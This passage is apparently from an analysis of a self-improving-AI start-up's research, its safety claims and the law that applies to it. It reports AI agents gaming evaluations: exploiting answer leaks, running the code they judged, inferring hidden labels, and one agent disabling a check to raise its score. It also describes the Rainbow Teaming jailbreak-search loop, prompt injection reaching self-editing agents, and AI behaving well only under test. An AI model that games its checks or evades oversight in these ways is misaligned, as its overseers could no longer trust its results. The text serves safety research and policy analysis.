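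The agents found other ways to game the measure. They spotted patterns in the mathematics and coding data that gave away the answers without the teacher's help. On the coding task, they also ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden labels by watching how the score changed with their guesses. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around 10 for hundreds of hours of work.

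The findings transferred unevenly. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding. A second worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied there on an ability the student mostly lacked. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their set-up was more to blame than the method, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

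They conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They can still understand the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for results.

### Several tests and a sealed one

Anthropic followed this up in August with agents that looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is the test. It reports that agents given proposals by experienced safety researchers ended up with no better methods than agents without them, though the agents given proposals were free to abandon them.

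How well the agents' methods worked on new tests depended heavily on which tests the agents had used to develop them. In one experiment, agents worked on a single benchmark of *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Their winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and the best possible score. On two benchmarks the agents had not worked on, it closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, scoring minus 11.9 per cent. When other agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, their leading methods beat the untrained model on a separate, sealed benchmark for all ten faults.

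Anthropic's monitors confirmed 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 proposals, or 2.4 per cent. The most common was resubmitting unchanged code in case it scored higher by chance. The rate is much lower than in Weco AI's experiments, but it counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. The monitors relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal cheating in future models.

Using several tests during the search and a sealed one at the end is therefore a good defence, but the sealed test works only until researchers use it to choose between methods, as Anthropic did before its later checks on larger models. After that, the test is part of the search and they need a new one.

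In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try to improve the evaluator along with the agents. Their search runs in stages, and one fixed evaluator grades all the work in each stage. A new evaluator can replace it at the end of a stage only if it does better on examples with known answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so an agent can't keep a high score it got by learning what that evaluator rewarded.

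A fixed AI reviewer favoured AI-written research papers, accepting them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted, which produced a reviewer about equally strict with both kinds of paper. When these reviewers guided the search for better AI writers, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the resulting writers' papers, compared with 21.8 per cent when the search used a fixed reviewer. But no human reviewed the papers, so we don't know whether the science was better.

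This is close to the system GV has in mind. But the evaluators improved only because people had supplied reliable judgements to compare them with, and for many scientific questions nobody has such judgements yet.

### From five minutes to several years

Recursive's June benchmarks gave quick results, but its investors also hope for new medicines and batteries, which take much longer to test.

Cao and Haiqian Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the difficulty of judging new ideas the "verifier gap". In its milder form, people know what success would look like but have to wait to find out whether an idea achieves it. A drug may need years of clinical trials, and a new material has to survive stress tests and larger-scale production.

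The delay matters most when each improvement builds on the last. The durations below are assumptions, and real tests vary widely:

| Test | Time per test | Rounds in a year | Time for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 5 minutes | 105,120 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Ageing a battery | 3 months | 4 | 5 years |
| Testing a drug in patients | 2 years | 0.5 | 40 years |

A company could spend more money to test a thousand batteries at once and pick the best, but it would still have to wait three months for the results before starting the next generation.

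Some sciences don't have this problem because the answers already exist. For example, a computer can test a new forecasting method by predicting the weather for a past date and immediately comparing the prediction with the records. Srikanth and colleagues saw some of their largest gains in weather forecasting. In every run, both improved agents they tested arrived at the same kind of change to the forecasting model's calculations. Fields with good historical data are therefore a promising next step after AI research.

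For questions that take longer to test, Cao and Yang suggest a *surrogate verifier*, a quick estimate of how the real test will turn out. Even a fairly crude simulation can save a great deal of time. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 possible drugs work. A simulation that recognises eight of them, and wrongly passes 1 per cent of the rest, would leave 108 to test in the laboratory. About one in 14 of those would work, compared with one in 1,000 of the original set.

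A simulation that stands in for real results becomes less reliable once a search starts optimising against it, because the search will favour drugs that exploit the simulation's mistakes. Cao and Yang give the example of Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, including those for judging what was worth pursuing. Some of the rules ended up with credit they hadn't earned. The remedy is to correct the simulation whenever real results arrive, which in medicine may be years later.

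### When nobody knows what to measure

The verifier gap is harder to close when no test exists. Cao and Yang point out that the value of concepts such as entropy and the gene became clear through the theories and experiments they later made possible, not through a higher score on an existing measure. An evaluator designed before a concept exists may be unable to recognise its importance.

Cao and Yang rank AI systems by how far they can create both new concepts and new standards for judging those concepts. They place no current system at the top level. In most successful discovery programs, people supply the framework for the search and choose the test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a partial exception, because its standards change during the search.

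This sets a very high bar, since human scientists can't reliably recognise an important concept in advance either. Scientists partly get around this because many of them follow their curiosity and find out later which ideas were useful. Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need something similar, with groups of agents that keep apparently useless ideas until a use turns up. That is a good argument for the founders' archives. But an archive of agents can grow by a few files at a time at little cost, while pursuing a scientific idea may mean paying for years of experiments that show no benefit, so someone still has to decide which ideas to fund.

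### What simulation and robots can speed up

Socher argues that almost every science follows the same steps as AI research, but validation can take anywhere from minutes to years, depending on the field. For the slow sciences, his Eureka machine would rely mainly on simulations and automated laboratories.

Simulation would remove much of that delay where people can trust it. They have to check it against real experiments, and those comparisons are most informative about cases similar to the ones already tested. An open-ended search looks for things unlike anything tried before, so simulation is least trustworthy for the search's most interesting discoveries.

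Automated laboratories can run experiments all night and test many samples side by side. That would help a lot in chemistry, where a reaction may take minutes but people spend much of their time preparing it. But a robot can't make a patient's disease progress faster. Heat can age a battery faster, but the heated battery is then a surrogate for one in ordinary use. Neither simulations nor robots help judge a concept that nobody yet knows how to test.

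The plan would be more convincing if Recursive took on fields in order of how quickly it could check the results. It could start with software, then move to subjects with good historical records, then to fast laboratory chemistry, and only later to medicine. Several of the uses GV mentions, including new drugs, batteries and fusion power, would come late.

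## What supports the company's promise of safety

If people can't check a loop's results as fast as it produces them, a lot depends on how careful the company is. In May 2026, Recursive promised on its home page, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety." In his essay that month, Clune wrote that the company would "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology became more powerful. GV credits the founders with a "commitment to safety" but gives no details.

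These promises commit the company to very little. In a firmer one, the company would state what it measures, what result would worry it and what it would then do. For example, it might promise not to let a system retrain its own base model until outside testers had examined the previous version.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Recursive had a safety framework, a named safety team, an outside evaluation or any conditions under which it would stop. It may have some of these privately. With fewer than 30 staff in May, several of whom have worked on safety testing, it may see little need for a separate team. But outsiders can't hold a company to rules they haven't seen. OpenAI, by comparison, has advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* in San Francisco and London, the two cities where Recursive has offices.

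Amazon's July announcement describes Recursive's AI as conducting experiments on "how to safely improve itself". It cites the results of the three June benchmarks, none of which measured safety. The closest thing to a safety measure in that work was the checks for reward hacking, which mainly helped keep the scores valid. Socher also said in the announcement that the company's advantage would compound "as our research loops run autonomously". He later promised that people would supervise the system and be able to interrupt it. That is compatible with running the loops autonomously, but he hasn't said what the supervisors would look for or what would make them step in.

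Clune's "as needed" is reasonable in principle, since a small model that trains for five minutes doesn't need elaborate precautions. The weakness is that the company alone decides when precautions are needed, and it will probably have to decide while investors are waiting for results.

### Rainbow Teaming

The founders' better evidence is their research. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. With a language model, people usually do this by writing prompts that try to get harmful answers. This is slow, and people tend to keep using the tricks they already know. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automated the work with an archive of prompts. Rocktäschel co-wrote the paper, as did Jakob Foerster, who now argues for keeping people in the loop.

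The archive is a grid. Its ten rows are types of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and its ten columns are styles of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, and pick a different cell to fill. Cells with weak prompts are more likely to come up.
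2. Have one language model, the *mutator*, rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the type of risk and then for the style.
3. Throw the new prompt away if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Send it to the model under test, the *target*.
5. Have another model, the *judge*, compare the target's answer with its answer to the prompt already in that cell. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer keeps the place.

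The judge compares two answers because a fixed scale has a maximum. Once a prompt scored ten out of ten, a better one couldn't score higher. Samvelyan and colleagues also thought comparisons would be harder to game.

The search moves prompts between cells because a trick that works for one kind of harm often works for another with small changes. When the researchers made it start from scratch each time, or confined each prompt to its own cell, it found fewer successful attacks. This result, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, supports the founders' belief in archives. Without step 3, the share of successful prompts rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but many cells held nearly the same prompt, which makes the grid much less useful for mapping a model's weaknesses.

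After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from two of Meta's Llama models, and 98 per cent from two other small models, Mistral and Vicuna. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't describe current models. On average, the prompts were about half as successful on models they hadn't been designed for.

The researchers next tried to repair one of the Llama models. They ran the search 15 times, which gave them 1,500 prompts, and had a larger model write safe refusals to 1,200 of these. They trained the smaller model on the refusals and kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

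| Test of the Llama model | Unsafe answers before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 unused prompts, with GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, with a safety classifier as judge | 95% | 0.7% |
| Attacks from a different automated method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the retrained model | 92% | 39% |

The retraining barely affected the model's scores on two tests of general ability. The model also succeeded against a different method of attack, which is encouraging because it hadn't trained on attacks of that kind.

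The last row is the most important for Recursive. On the unused prompts, the repaired model gave unsafe answers 0.3 per cent of the time, or about once in 300. Those prompts came from searches against the old model, so this figure measures how well the repair covers weaknesses like those already found. A new search that could adapt to the repaired model still filled 39 of the 100 cells with working attacks.

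More rounds of retraining would probably help. Samvelyan and colleagues expected them to make the model more robust, but reported only one. If each round cut the rate by the same proportion as the first, which is an assumption, it would take six rounds to get below 1 per cent.

Socher's account of the method is more optimistic. He told Brandom that two AIs "co-evolve" over millions of iterations and that the model under attack becomes "safer and safer". In the 2024 experiment, the target model stayed the same throughout each search, and the researchers retrained it once. The method might develop into what Socher describes, and large laboratories may already use it that way, but the published results don't cover that version.

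The automated judges were also imperfect, but GPT-4 agreed with a person about whether an answer was unsafe 81 per cent of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other (83 per cent). In a separate test on cybersecurity, automated judges classed every prompt in the grid as a success, but human experts accepted only 80 to 94 per cent of them, depending on the target. A developer who trusted the automated figure would have overestimated the danger, while one whose judge missed harmful answers would underestimate it.

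### Automated Capability Discovery

People choose the rows and columns in Rainbow Teaming, so the search covers only the kinds of harm they have thought of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) tried to remove that limit in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. All three now work at Recursive.

In this method, one model, the "scientist", creates tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new type, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. It discards proposals that are too similar to existing tasks. If the task is new enough, the subject attempts it several times, and the system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a weakness if it consistently fails.

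When OpenAI's GPT-4o tested itself in this way, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 different tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to do three simple sums in a row. A developer who had seen only the riddle would have expected it to manage the sums.

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. The reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic marking. But the marking was slightly too generous, and the reviewers agreed with it least on the tasks they rated very difficult. That is a problem for using the method on a superintelligence, because the most difficult tasks would matter most.

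The search was also incomplete, since about a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had found, including some kinds that GPT-4o had not tried on itself. So a model that examines itself can miss things another model would find. Recursive wants a system that finds its own shortcomings, and this result is a good argument for having a different model check as well.

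Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to "augment, not replace" existing safety tests. They also ran all the code the models wrote in sealed containers, with no access to the internet or the computer's own files. Together with the fixed evaluators in Hyperagents, these containers are some evidence, beyond a general promise, that Clune's group takes practical precautions when it runs experiments.

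The method is useful for more than safety. Lu and colleagues point out that a model could improve itself by training on the tasks it invents. A company can therefore do this research for commercial reasons and truthfully call it safety work, so the amount Recursive does isn't a measure of how much it gives up for safety.

### Aims, and behaviour that changes under test

Both methods examine a finished model's replies to prompts. They can show that it gives dangerous instructions or fails at simple sums, but they provide much less evidence about what a system would do over many days of research when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

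For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a check to raise its score wrote nothing offensive or criminal. Someone could add a row for "sabotaging an evaluation" to the Rainbow Teaming grid, but a prompt that asks a model to sabotage a test only measures whether it obeys, not whether it would do so without being asked. Lu and colleagues' experiments had a similar limit, since they used only single exchanges of text and left multi-step agent tasks for later work.

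A clean result from many tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a system attempts 1,330 tasks and never misbehaves. If those tasks are a fair sample of its work, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves on less than about 0.23 per cent of tasks. But a system that runs 28,800 experiments a day could still misbehave up to about 65 times a day.

Even that calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as outside them. An AI system could behave well only during tests if it can recognise them and has a reason to pass, and a more capable system should be better at recognising them. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this. People would also need to watch the system while it is in use, or look inside the model for signs of its goals.

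A system that rewrites itself makes all of this harder, because a test result applies only to the version tested. A later version might lose its trained refusals while learning to write faster code. Testing every version would help, as long as the tests kept up with the changes and the system had no access to them. These tools could well be part of a good safety plan for Recursive, but they can't be enough on their own.

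### What American law requires

Unlike the proposed bans, several state laws on advanced AI have already passed. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both depend mainly on the amount of computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*, and it is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports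 that the two laws cover the same models.

Recursive raised $650 million, but investment isn't revenue. Alphabet's revenue wouldn't count either unless Alphabet controlled the company, and all the investors in the main round together seem to have bought only about 14 per cent. So Recursive is very unlikely to be a large frontier developer in 2027. Its duties in New York would depend on the size of its models:

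| Duty in New York | Largest model below 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶, revenue of $500 million or less | Above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
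| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Report regularly to the state on risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties named in the law | None | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which are useful to customers but reveal little about danger. A middle-sized developer would have to report a serious incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. But the law sets no fine for a developer of that size that fails to report. California's rules are similar. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report, while an analysis for the California Legislature describes the penalties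 as applying to large ones.

Recursive is probably in the first column now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier developers. Recursive has also made its own model, Flint, but models that run on a laptop are usually far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

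Moving to the second column would be expensive but possible. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 30 per cent efficiency Socher described, 10²⁶ operations would take about 93 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $278 million, or two thirds of the value of the company's contract with Amazon. Newer chips would lower the cost.

Recursive could also reach the threshold gradually, because New York counts the original training and any later modifications together. Each time a system retrained the same model, it would add to the total. The law is less clear about what would happen if Recursive downloaded a very large model from someone else and improved it. One could read it as including the first developer's computing, which would make Recursive a frontier developer immediately.

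Five-minute experiments that each train a separate small model don't add up to a frontier model, however many the search runs. A company could automate all of its research this way without reaching the threshold. A developer has to publish its report only when it makes a model available to someone else, so a frontier-scale research system used only inside the company wouldn't trigger that duty. New York does require reports on the risks of internal use, which would be the most relevant duty for Recursive, but only from large frontier developers.

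An earlier version of New York's law might have applied more widely. It defined the largest developers by computing instead of revenue, and MultiState says it covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. A $278 million training run would have exceeded that threshold even if the company had no sales. The amended law spares young companies a lot of paperwork, which is a legitimate aim, but it also lets a start-up spend hundreds of millions of dollars on self-improving AI before the main safety duties apply to it.

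In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The audits would provide the outside evaluation missing at Recursive, but only large frontier developers must have them.

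New York's ban on false statements could eventually make Recursive's promise more meaningful. If the company became a frontier developer and claimed to have run a test that it hadn't, it would risk breaking the law. But it would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize safety".

### Britain and the European Union

The EU's AI Act can apply to a company anywhere if it offers a model on the European market. Recursive's London office doesn't bring it under EU law, since the United Kingdom has left the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Whatever its revenue, the developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

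On the same assumptions as before, a training run of that size would cost about $28 million, which Recursive could easily afford. The EU would therefore be the first of these authorities to impose serious duties on the company if it sold such a model there. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the EU requires disclosures directly to regulators, while California requires developers to post theirs online, so the public might still see little of what Recursive disclosed in the EU. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a system that Recursive used only for its own experiments could again fall outside the rules.

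Britain has so far relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' agreement. The institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to assess risks and to develop and test safeguards. Recursive could invite the institute to examine the Eureka Machine, and an independent report would do more for the company's credibility than another statement of its values.

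### Missing reports and agents with inside access

Even companies that obey all these laws may disclose little about self-improvement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in January that the new transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated AI research. Outsiders learn about such research almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases."

Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint in RAND's October paper, arguing that without systematic reports from the large laboratories, a government might notice an acceleration only after much more capable models had appeared. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* had warned that such a delay could lead governments to miss new threats from weapons or cyberattacks and lose the chance to prepare.

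The delay could be short. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months. New York requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year.

Sarma and colleagues also think research agents are already a security problem. These agents need a trusted employee's level of access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over an agent could steal a model or, more subtly, influence the systems the agent helps build.

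Recursive's plan would increase this risk because its system would both search the web and have full access to itself. A prompt injection on a web page could therefore reach an agent that can change its own successor. If the change raised the score, or at least did no visible harm, the archive would keep it, and later versions could inherit it. People could return to an older version once they noticed, but they would have to work out which descendants were affected. Separating the agents that read the web from those that can edit the system would reduce the danger but slow the system somewhat.

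The RAND paper proposes policy options meant to work whether self-improvement turns out to be fast or slow, which is sensible when researchers disagree so much about how strong the self-improvement loop is. CSET favours collecting evidence on automation more systematically, which would help in either case. In its August proposals, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and for the centre to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI.

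Any new rule would need a better trigger than revenue. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from the kinds of self-improvement that need stronger safeguards. One possible trigger is the share of research that AI directs without human approval. That share would be harder to measure than sales, and companies could argue about what counts as approval. But a rule based on it would apply to Recursive early, while the company was still small enough to change how its system works.
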